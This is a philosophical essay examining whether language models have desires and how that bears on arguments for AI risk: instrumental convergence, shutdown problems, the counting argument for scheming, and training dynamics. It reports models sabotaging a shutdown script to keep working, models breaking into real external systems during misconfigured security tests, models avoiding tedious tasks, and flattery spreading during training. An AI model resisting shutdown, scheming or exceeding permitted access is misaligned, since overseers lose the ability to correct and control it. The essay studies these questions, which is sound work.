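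Other philosophers doubt that language models are agents at all. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply theories that tie the mind to a living body, and object that a model, unlike an organism, is not the product of its own activity. This difference is real, but the action account and interpretationism don't make it relevant to desire. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue on more practical grounds that software built around a language model inherits the model's unpredictability and tendency to make things up, so people should not assume that it can sustain coherent goals. That is partly a claim about how well agents work, which can be tested and may change from one model to the next.

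Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take it as obvious that models answer questions, and infer that models have whatever beliefs and intentions answering requires. Both arguments connect meaningful speech with intention, so the dispute is over whether it is more certain that ChatGPT answers us or that it intends nothing. Interpretationists can say that the answering is evidence of the intention, but someone who thinks intentions are inner states of a particular kind will not accept that.

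Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that language models lack all such mental states because they only predict the next word. What a system was trained to do is not a full description of what it does. Natural selection favored ancestors who had more descendants, but people also want other things, such as tea. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes a subtler version of the argument, claiming that the choices of a next-word predictor must form cycles. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't show that language models lack desires, because people have desires even though their preferences sometimes form cycles.

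### A model in a maze

Some of these questions can be tested experimentally. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, grid maps made of text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It did worse when the grids were bigger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a preference for certain directions.

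In some grids the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but in 17 per cent it picked up the useless key on the way. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were suboptimal, and three-quarters of those went towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs.

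The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because keys bring progress in most games. We could describe this as a weak desire for keys left over from training, or as closer to a rat's habit of pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants. Or the model may have had only the goal it was given and sometimes failed to notice that there was no door. A devaluation test would help distinguish a habit from an oversight. If the instructions deducted points for each key, a model that had merely overlooked the missing door should fetch keys only when it thinks the door is worth the lost points, while a habit should persist however large the deduction.

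Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On average they placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were poor at finding walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent on average would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the reconstruction was far from a perfect match for the model's behaviour, because the model's moves as a whole fitted the real grid slightly better.

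Other probes recovered part of a plan. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. The best probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing.

Millière and Buckner point out that a probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, researchers must also alter the information and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. So the model's activity contains a rough map, a goal and the beginnings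 of a plan, but nobody has yet shown that these particular states guide its choices.

### What models choose

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to discover what models prefer across a much wider range of outcomes. According to Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of outcomes. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a random variation, σ:

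P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's average utility is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. Utilities of this kind fitted the models' choices well, and the fit was better for larger models. The choices also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, rephrased them or put unrelated text in front. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models.

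Trhlik and colleagues objected that none of these changes gave the model a different task. They asked five models, including Sonnet 4.6, to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The models still ranked broad categories of the 50 outcomes in much the same order, but the order within a category often changed. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another also shifted, by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that treated one life in some region as worth two elsewhere might, in another task, treat it as worth about five, or less than one.

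They also asked the models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes". All five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more when they had no task, and the Global South more when they were writing a video script. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect, so this was more than random variation.

A defender of Mazeika and colleagues could say that a model writing a Reddit post chooses what such a post would say, as a novelist might give a character opinions she doesn't share. The video script required the model to speak as the user. But then we need some reason to think that the model's answer to the question asked on its own reflects what the model itself prefers, since that answer may just be another kind of writing with its own conventions.

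A better test might be to make models act on their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

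In another experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote the others by letting models write freely and working backwards to questions that would produce similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of real ones. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The gap was 310 points on the chess rating scale, which means that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time.

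The preference for leisure questions may show only that models favour prompts with familiar answers, because the researchers built those questions to elicit text that models already tend to write. The models also preferred well-written questions, and questions built from a model's own prose may be better written than those on Quora. The aversion to tedium is harder to explain away, because Wang and colleagues compared jobs of similar length and developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

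Calling these preferences "revealed" raises another difficulty. Economists trust a choice more when the person has to live with the consequences, because people care what happens to them. Having to sort 160 words is a burden to a model only if it minds sorting words, which is part of what we wanted to find out. The experiments do show stable dispositions to choose, and Wang and colleagues claim no more than that.

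### Whether the marks go together

No study described here measured stable choice, planning, an inner representation of the goal, persistence and self-report in the same model. The evidence of planning and inner maps comes from GPT-OSS-20B, while Everitt and colleagues' evidence of persistence comes from eight models from early 2025. Some studies have compared two of these marks, with mixed results.

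Self-report is the sign of desire that least reliably accompanies the others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared models' stated preferences among news sources with the sources they favoured in practice, and found that the match varied widely by model and source. Wang and colleagues cite similar findings about values, including one study in which different models reported nearly identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them. Some of the gap may come from the method, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how its size depends on the way researchers ask. People also misreport what they want, so a gap alone doesn't count against models having desires.

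A model's preferences may also affect what it chooses without affecting how hard it works. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. Human preferences normally motivate effort as well as choice. A child who always picks ice cream over fruit, for example, will usually tidy her room for ice cream. If a model reliably picks one task over another but will not work harder to get it, its preference lacks this link to effort. However, the models may already have been doing their best, in which case no incentive could have improved their work.

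Choices seem to fit together better in more capable models. Wang and colleagues found that cycles became rarer, and preferences stronger, as models' general ability increased. Random choices between each pair of three options would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Another 2026 study, by Yamin and colleagues, found only moderate coherence. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies between different ways of asking, though the models in that study were standing in for people whose preferences they had read about.

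Trhlik and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Of their five models, Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its task. Its ranking of countries changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, against 15 for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and a capable model may simply be better at writing what each task calls for. The two findings are also compatible, because a model could be more consistent within one task and differ more between tasks.

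That would favour the first of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies, that each session produces an agent with its own desires. Their other reply, that the model always aims to please the user, is consistent with models avoiding unwelcome truths, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would rather invent metaphors than sort words for the same user. If the first reply is right, Sonnet 4.6's preferences while writing a news article may be weak evidence of what it will pursue as a coding agent.

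## Which arguments about dangerous AI need wanting to be one property

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the usual case for expecting a catastrophe from AI in order to look for gaps in it. The case starts with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed". But a thermostat, a rat and a coding agent may be goal-directed in different ways, and an argument can fail because "goal" means something more demanding in the conclusion than in a premise.

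Such a shift in meaning may do little harm if wanting is one property, but otherwise it can leave the conclusion unsupported. So it helps to check what "want" or "goal" means in each premise of the main arguments.

### Ability and wanting

In 2023, some people had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* that the models' lack of wants and their poor performance on long tasks were more or less the same fact. He and Yudkowsky later made a similar argument in the third chapter of their book. It runs roughly as follows:

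1. Long, difficult tasks involve obstacles that nobody foresaw. An AI can complete them reliably only if it keeps turning back towards its target whatever gets in the way.
2. To keep turning back towards a target is to want it. ("Want" describes only behaviour.)
3. So an AI that can reliably complete long, difficult tasks wants something. ("Want" has the same meaning.)
4. What it wants will probably differ from what its developers intended. ("Want" now means steering towards an outcome that stays the same outside training.)
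5. If people try to shut it down, it will deal with them as it deals with other obstacles. ("Want" now means steering past anything that threatens the outcome, including things outside the task.)

Soares illustrates the second premise with a blender. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. For the fourth premise, he uses human evolution. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that people wanted as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control made it clear that people had instead wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which had tended to lead to descendants. For the fifth, he warns that such an AI would treat you as just another obstacle to its plans.

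In *Computers Don't Want*, Fortnow objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present wanting as a way of describing AI, but in later chapters reason as though AI had preferences and acted in its own interest. He mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like. He says we should not mistake our inability to understand a program for evidence that it has desires.

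None of this refutes the first three premises, which could be true of a machine with no inner life. As one of Fortnow's readers suggested, Rice's theorem also gives us a reason to describe programs by what they steer towards, since we often cannot predict what they will do from their code. The last two premises depend on predicting what an AI will do in new circumstances from a description of what it has done, so Fortnow's complaint damages them more.

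### The chess engine

A chess engine shows how that prediction can fail. It gets past obstacles its opponent puts on the board, but doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that it also doesn't bait weak players into mistakes, look for more games to win, or protest if its opponent makes an illegal move. The post concludes that "trying to win" describes the engine well only if we limit ourselves to legal chess moves. Many utility functions would rank those moves the same way, but few of them would also favour winning by other means.

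A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, replied that chess engines are safe because they can do so few things, not because they lack goals. If a system can output only chess moves, we can list its possible outputs in advance and see that none is dangerous. Nobody can do this for a general system. According to this reply, the chess example was meant only to show that a machine can pursue one goal over a long series of decisions.

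The two sides agree about how the engine behaves, so whether it "has a goal" is partly a dispute about a word. The reason the engine doesn't resist shutdown matters more for the fifth premise. Suppose we gave it an extra move that disabled its off switch. The move wouldn't improve its position on the board, so an engine that searches through future board positions would play something else. To make it protect itself, we would also have to add to its model that people can interrupt games, and score an interrupted game as a loss. It would then use the extra move whenever it predicted that someone would reach for the switch. So two engines could be equally good at chess but differ in whether they resist shutdown, depending on what they can do, what their models include and how they score an interruption.

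General agents are likely to have the first two. An agent that runs a project in the real world needs to know that people can stop it, and it may have ways to prevent them from doing so. But it could still treat an interruption as acceptable. A later reviewer of Soares's post notes that an AI, like a person, could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that the second desire could override the first when they conflict. The reviewer adds that an AI's wanting might not extend to new opportunities to turn on its developers, and that people could choose not to build systems that pursue long projects on their own.

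Another reader objected that an AI might want things only in the sense that it finds good ways to do whatever someone has asked. People could then change what it wants by asking for something else. Defenders of the post replied that this would still be wanting, and that whether people can redirect it is a separate question. They are right, but if the questions are separate, the fourth premise does not follow from the first three.

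In *The Road to Wanting*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat wanting as a matter of degree, increasing gradually from thermostats to wasps to beavers. A thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at a low reading will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp drag a cricket to its burrow and go in to inspect it before taking the cricket inside. Each time, Fabre moved the cricket, and the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times in all. In another colony of the same species, a wasp gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. A beaver can probably go further and fetch different twigs when the first ones turn out to be rotten.

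This series combines several abilities, including learning from failure, predicting consequences and searching for a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think they develop together because each makes an animal more successful in more situations. That would give them a common cause, which a unified property needs. But the list doesn't include resisting interference or keeping the same aim in a different setting. The argument works only if these two traits accompany the listed abilities, and the chess engine has much of the planning ability without either trait.

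### Instrumental convergence

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid destruction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody would have to program these drives in, because they follow from assuming that the system behaves rationally with respect to some goal. Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates several claims that its defenders often run together, and with their help we can set out the argument like this:

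1. For a wide range of final goals, surviving and gaining resources would make success more likely. ("Goal" means any outcome that something could bring about.)
2. Intelligent agents do what makes their goals more likely to succeed. ("Goal" means an outcome that the agent represents and plans for.)
3. So intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to try to survive and gain resources. ("Goal" has the same meaning as in the second premise.)
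4. So many of them would do this even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity. ("Goal" now means an outcome that outweighs everything else the agent cares about.)

The first premise is true even of a thermostat, since a room is more likely to stay at 20 degrees if nobody unplugs the thermostat, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat will act to prevent this. The second premise excludes thermostats, and it may also exclude some animal motivation. Balleine's rats, for example, did not at first press the food lever more when they were hungry. If an AI's goals were like that, it might work hard at its task without ever acting to avoid being switched off.

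Thorstad objects mainly to the step from the third claim to the fourth. He has many uses for money, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents usually have more than one goal, so showing that power would serve one of an agent's goals does not show that the agent would seek power.

Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of finishing its work if it lets people switch it off, and a 90 per cent chance if it stops them. If finishing is worth 1 to the agent and nothing else matters to it, then stopping them is worth 0.9 and letting them is worth 0.2. Now suppose the agent also minds disobeying people, so that stopping them is worth 0.9 − c, where c is how much it minds. It will then stop them only if c is less than 0.7. The agent has the same reason to survive in both cases, but in the second it will let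 people switch it off if c is greater than 0.7.

This helps Thorstad's opponents as well. If c is 0.5, the agent has a real objection to disobeying and disobeys anyway. So an AI could care about people and still be dangerous, if it cared too little about them compared with what it stood to gain. Thorstad answers that misalignment can be much milder than this. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to fear it.

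*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of instrumental convergence. It argues that a human power to override an AI gets in the way of the AI's goal, whatever that goal is, but concedes that we cannot predict what the AI will do if we know only the direction of an incentive and not its size.

The argument also has mathematical versions. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Given six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, except for what happens as a result. This amounts to setting c at 0 in the calculation above. The theorem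 is therefore about agents that care only about outcomes, and it doesn't cover an agent that objects to tampering as such.

Thorstad compares such an agent with his dog, which picked something up on a walk and dropped it when asked. The dog preferred eating it to not eating it, but also had a preference about what to do if its owner objected. The example is not evidence that developers can reliably give an AI this second kind of preference, which is a practical question.

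Thorstad recounts experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether 13 language models resist shutdown. The researchers gave the models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) managed to keep answering problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. It fell to 2 per cent for Grok 4 once the researchers said that this instruction took priority over all others. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

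Unlike a chess engine, these models could affect their own shutdown, and some resisted it. That supports the reply that engines are safe because they are narrow. But adding only a sentence or two to the prompt removed most of the resistance. This suggests that the models were trying to finish what they had been asked to do and placed little or no value on surviving for any other purpose.

An AI could also have a goal of self-preservation without reasoning its way to one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions that people might deliberately give it such a goal because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity, or just want it to seem more human.

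The convergence argument does not require desire to be a natural kind that includes people, rats and machines. It does not depend on pleasure or learning from reward, since an agent with neither could still reason about how to survive. It does require one system to represent an outcome, consider a wide range of means to it, and put it ahead of almost everything else. Engineers could build a system with all three features even if the features have no common cause in nature. But unless they have one, finding the first two in an AI is not much evidence of the third.

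### The counting argument

A schemer, in the sense that matters here, is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting schemers in a long report. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the chance at about 25 per cent that ordinary training on long, varied, real-world tasks would produce one, given a model that was coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than people. One of the arguments he considers is about numbers:

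1. Training will produce a capable model that pursues some goal. ("Goal" means an outcome that the model plans for. Carlsmith assumes this premise and does not defend it.)
2. If the model is not a schemer, it will score well only if its goal is close to what training rewards. ("Goal" could mean anything that explains its good behaviour, including a collection of habits.)
3. If it is a schemer, it can score well with almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well in order to protect that goal. ("Goal" now means something separate from the model's abilities, which could be replaced while they stayed the same.)
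4. So most of the possible goals that lead to a high score would make the model a schemer. ("Goal" has the same meaning as in the third premise.)
5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that collects coins honestly has to value coins, the reward itself, or something that closely accompanies coins. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it understood that collecting coins now would let it pursue that goal later.

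Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it because he doubts the last step. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them, counting restaurants gives a 10/11 chance that he had Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and if we have no idea which cuisine he prefers, the chance is closer to 1/2. Training may similarly favour one type of model over another, however many goals each type could have.

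Training can also select goals that are very rare. Suppose there are 2^100 goals that lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't. If each step of training can halve the range of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may take over a million. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would prevent it.

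In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject both versions, comparing them with an argument that neural networks can never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, and it learned to add. The number of ways to answer all such problems that get those 992 right has over 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways are useless on other problems. If we could infer what training produces by counting, the network should have memorised its 992 answers and failed at everything else.

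Evan Hubinger, who defends a different version of the counting argument, replied that they should have counted the programs that produce each pattern of behaviour, not the patterns, because far more programs produce a simple pattern than a complex one. Suppose a 100-bit program has to fit some points that lie on a line. If the instruction to draw the line takes up 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw the line. If memorising the points takes 60 bits, only 40 are left to vary, including any that determine what the program does with new points, so 2^40 programs memorise them. Line-drawers therefore outnumber memorisers by 2^40, or about a trillion, to one.

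Counted this way, the argument no longer implies that networks just memorise. One contributor to the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay explains how the argument might still favour schemers. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever is stored in the next piece of memory, and nearly everything that could be stored there is something other than helpfulness. The same contributor admits that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to track both the truth and its story, and that this counts somewhat against schemers.

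Another contributor asked what the counting adds if the argument depends on simplicity, and mentioned an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to move right instead. When they moved the coin in a small percentage of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those games. The program was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment shows only that a wrong goal is not inevitable when many goals fit the training.

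### The goal slot

Hubinger's way of counting answers the objection about memorising, but the explanation of how it favours schemers assumes the network has a place where it stores a goal. Carlsmith calls this place a goal slot and the rest of the system a goal-achieving engine. If we put a different goal in the slot, the engine will pursue it just as well.

Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, because an engine that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its current one, whereas a specialised network can take shortcuts. They also deny that goals explain behaviour in the way a slot would require. Their view, which they call goal reductionism, is that an AI learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and that "goal" is our word for a pattern in the resulting behaviour.

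Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate possible operation plans, scores each plan for the risk of a lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. We might say that the system's inner goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it considered an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope would expect it to choose an absurd plan that happened to get a mistakenly low score, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a cunning plot against lawyers.

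This is a good reason not to read too much into a component labelled "objective". It is less persuasive as a general argument against inner goals, because the example uses a poor scorer that has learned only from past plans. A critic also replied that training a system as a whole does not prevent it from developing separate parts. Evolution, for example, selected whole animals, which still developed separate organs such as hearts and livers.

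Belrose later explained that the attack on goal slots was a secondary argument. If we cannot infer what is likely by counting possibilities, the counting argument fails whether or not there is a slot. That is true of the strict version, but the hazy version is harder to dismiss. Belrose and Pope say that a similarly hazy argument once led researchers to expect, wrongly, that large networks would memorise. Researchers discovered the mistake by training networks and testing them on new problems. Scheming is harder to test for, because a schemer would try to pass the test. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt the hazy argument, but it is hardly enough to support their estimate that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

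Carlsmith is unsure that AI systems will have goal slots. He distinguishes clean goal-directedness, in which the goal and the engine are separate, from messy goal-directedness, which arises from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. He admits that the distinction is not very clear and is a matter of degree, and he suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar.

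Messiness affects the third premise of the counting argument. Carlsmith imagines two men of similar ability who apply for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while the other doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. The first man will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because he is gentle with the animals and the place horrifies him. If AI models' values also affect their abilities in this way, a schemer may do worse in training than a model that simply likes its tasks, and gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of the network's weights, would then tend to remove it. But people do succeed in jobs they take only for the money, and spies serve governments they despise, so the disadvantage might be slight.

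Scheming may also require cleaner goals than the training tasks do. A model could become a good assistant mostly by acquiring the right habits. To be a schemer, it would have to behave well because it had calculated that doing so would bring it power, and be ready to stop if the calculation changed. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and adapts to its opponents to some extent. It would have to be much more goal-directed before its good play could be part of a long-term plan.

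The counting argument depends more than the other two arguments on wanting being one property. Its second premise is about whatever makes a model score well, and its third is about a lasting goal that centrally controls all the model's behaviour. Anyone who moves from the second premise to the third assumes that a model with a goal that makes it score well could equally well have a lasting, central one. Carlsmith seems to recognise this problem. He thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways for the whole discussion of alignment to be badly misguided, but he adds that messy goals can also be dangerous, as they can be in people.

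### Harm without a further goal

Events in 2026 showed that AI can do serious harm without any of this. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was real. Anthropic found that in each case a single model was pursuing the exercise it had been given, with no sign of further goals, cooperation with other agents or attempts to evade oversight.

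The investigators blamed recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way would justify carrying on. In the most serious case, the model kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were not. When the investigators reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

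This looks like wishful thinking, which in a person would suggest a strong desire to continue. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. But the history included a statement that there was no internet access, so some of the difference may come from the model's trust in its instructions.

The test runs in these incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so they are the kind of long task that Soares had in mind, and the models got round a series of obstacles. But in some cases they also tried to stop the task, which an AI that treated every interruption as an obstacle would not do. One model abandoned its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued its attack when the investigators reran the episode. At least in these models,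 then, persistence at a task did not always come with a determination to keep going.

The models also gained access to things that would help with the exercise, much as the convergence argument predicts. However, people had supplied the goal, and it was modest. The models gave too little weight to the harm they might do, or too easily concluded that there was none. In the earlier calculation, c was too small. The tests were safe only if the models could not affect anything outside the exercise, just as a chess engine can only move pieces, but they could.

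The failure to find further goals is weaker evidence against scheming, because a schemer would hide them. But nothing that Anthropic reported needs a hidden goal to explain it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has also agreed to investigate the incidents.

Unified wants could still matter, because these harms were limited and ended when the tests did. An AI that permanently took power from humanity would presumably have to keep pursuing something after people had noticed and tried to stop it, and none of these models did that. But developers can measure and reduce recklessness without deciding what a model wants. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model involved took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

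## Whether more capable systems will come to want in a more unified way

If today's language models have at most patchy desires, that could be temporary. A person who keeps working against herself gets less done, so whatever makes AI systems more successful may also make their goals more unified. The pressure could come from the losses that inconsistent agents suffer, or from the way developers train AI systems.

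### The money pump

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers, it can lose money by trading in a circle. Starting with A, it pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. It then has A again and is 3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and arguments of this type are known as coherence arguments. Yudkowsky and others have used them to suggest that very capable agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility, which means always picking the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

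John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem in the 1940s that supports this idea. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, some set of utilities describes all its choices in this way. One condition rules out cycles.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that we can't infer from the theorem whether an agent pursues goals. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility. Nobody could pump money out of this robot, though we wouldn't say it was pursuing a goal. Likewise, the agent that paid 3 might enjoy swapping things, in which case it got what it paid for. To conclude that it lost, we have to assume that it cares only about what it ends up with. That is a fair assumption about systems that people build to get results, but those systems pursue outcomes because people demand results, and coherence adds little.

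Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about the shutdown button, questions the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Paris at 51,000 a year to the same job at 50,000, but has no preference between a job in Lagos and either Paris job. No set of utilities describes this agent, because the Lagos job would need the same utility as both Paris jobs, whose utilities differ. A trader could try to move the agent from the better Paris job to Lagos, and from there to the worse Paris job, but the agent can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation.

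The money pump shows that an agent with cyclical preferences will lose by its own standards if it cares only about what it ends up with and accepts every swap. So it has a reason to drop at least one of those preferences, but not to reduce its goals to one. Someone can consistently value tea, poetry and her friends, and an agent that lets people switch it off because it minds disobeying them is consistent too.

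The argument also depends on there being a single agent that loses. Trhlik and colleagues found that the rate at which a model trades one outcome for another depends on what it is writing. If a model would give up two of X for one Y when writing a news article, but would give the Y back for one X when writing a Reddit post, a trader who dealt with it in both settings could gain an X for nothing. But the model has lost an X only if the two sessions are counted together. If each session is a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might be, both agents got what they preferred and neither has anything to correct.

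### How training spreads a trait

Developers do add up the results, because they train one network on many tasks. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for how this changes the frequency of a behaviour:

gain per batch = constant × share of answers with the behaviour × their average advantage

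An answer's advantage is how far its reward exceeds the group's average, measured in standard deviations. A behaviour that appears in 40 per cent of answers with an average advantage of 0.5 gains 0.2 times the constant. One that appears in 1 per cent of answers with an average advantage of 2 gains only 0.02 times the constant, although it receives more reward each time. Beam's developers found that frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than frequency alone.

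A trait can also spread without earning any reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how. For a trait that we can read off from the answers themselves, the equation is:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.05, so flattery rises from 50 to 55 per cent of answers. The result is the same whatever caused the probabilities to change.

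Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model learning to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The equation closely tracked how much the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training.

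Hitchhiking of this sort gives no reason to expect unity, because a model could pick up dozens of unrelated tendencies that each happened to accompany good answers on some task. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing models in roughly this way, as many patterns of computation that particular contexts activate and that gain or lose influence in training. On that description, a model would become more unified if one pattern came to operate in most contexts.

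Varied training might lead more capable systems to want in a more unified way. A trick for passing one sort of coding test helps only there, but working out what the grader (whatever scores the model's answers, usually a program) will score highly, and providing it, can help almost anywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts, because training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more circumstances.

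*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model in which a system either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a local skill in each training environment, and what it learns in one environment partly carries over to others. Suppose each round of practice improves an approach by 1 in that environment, and reward-seeking also improves by 0.1 from practice in each other environment. With one environment, reward-seeking improves by 1 per round. With 100 environments, it improves by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, while a skill that does not carry over still improves by 1. Reward-seeking can therefore take over even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

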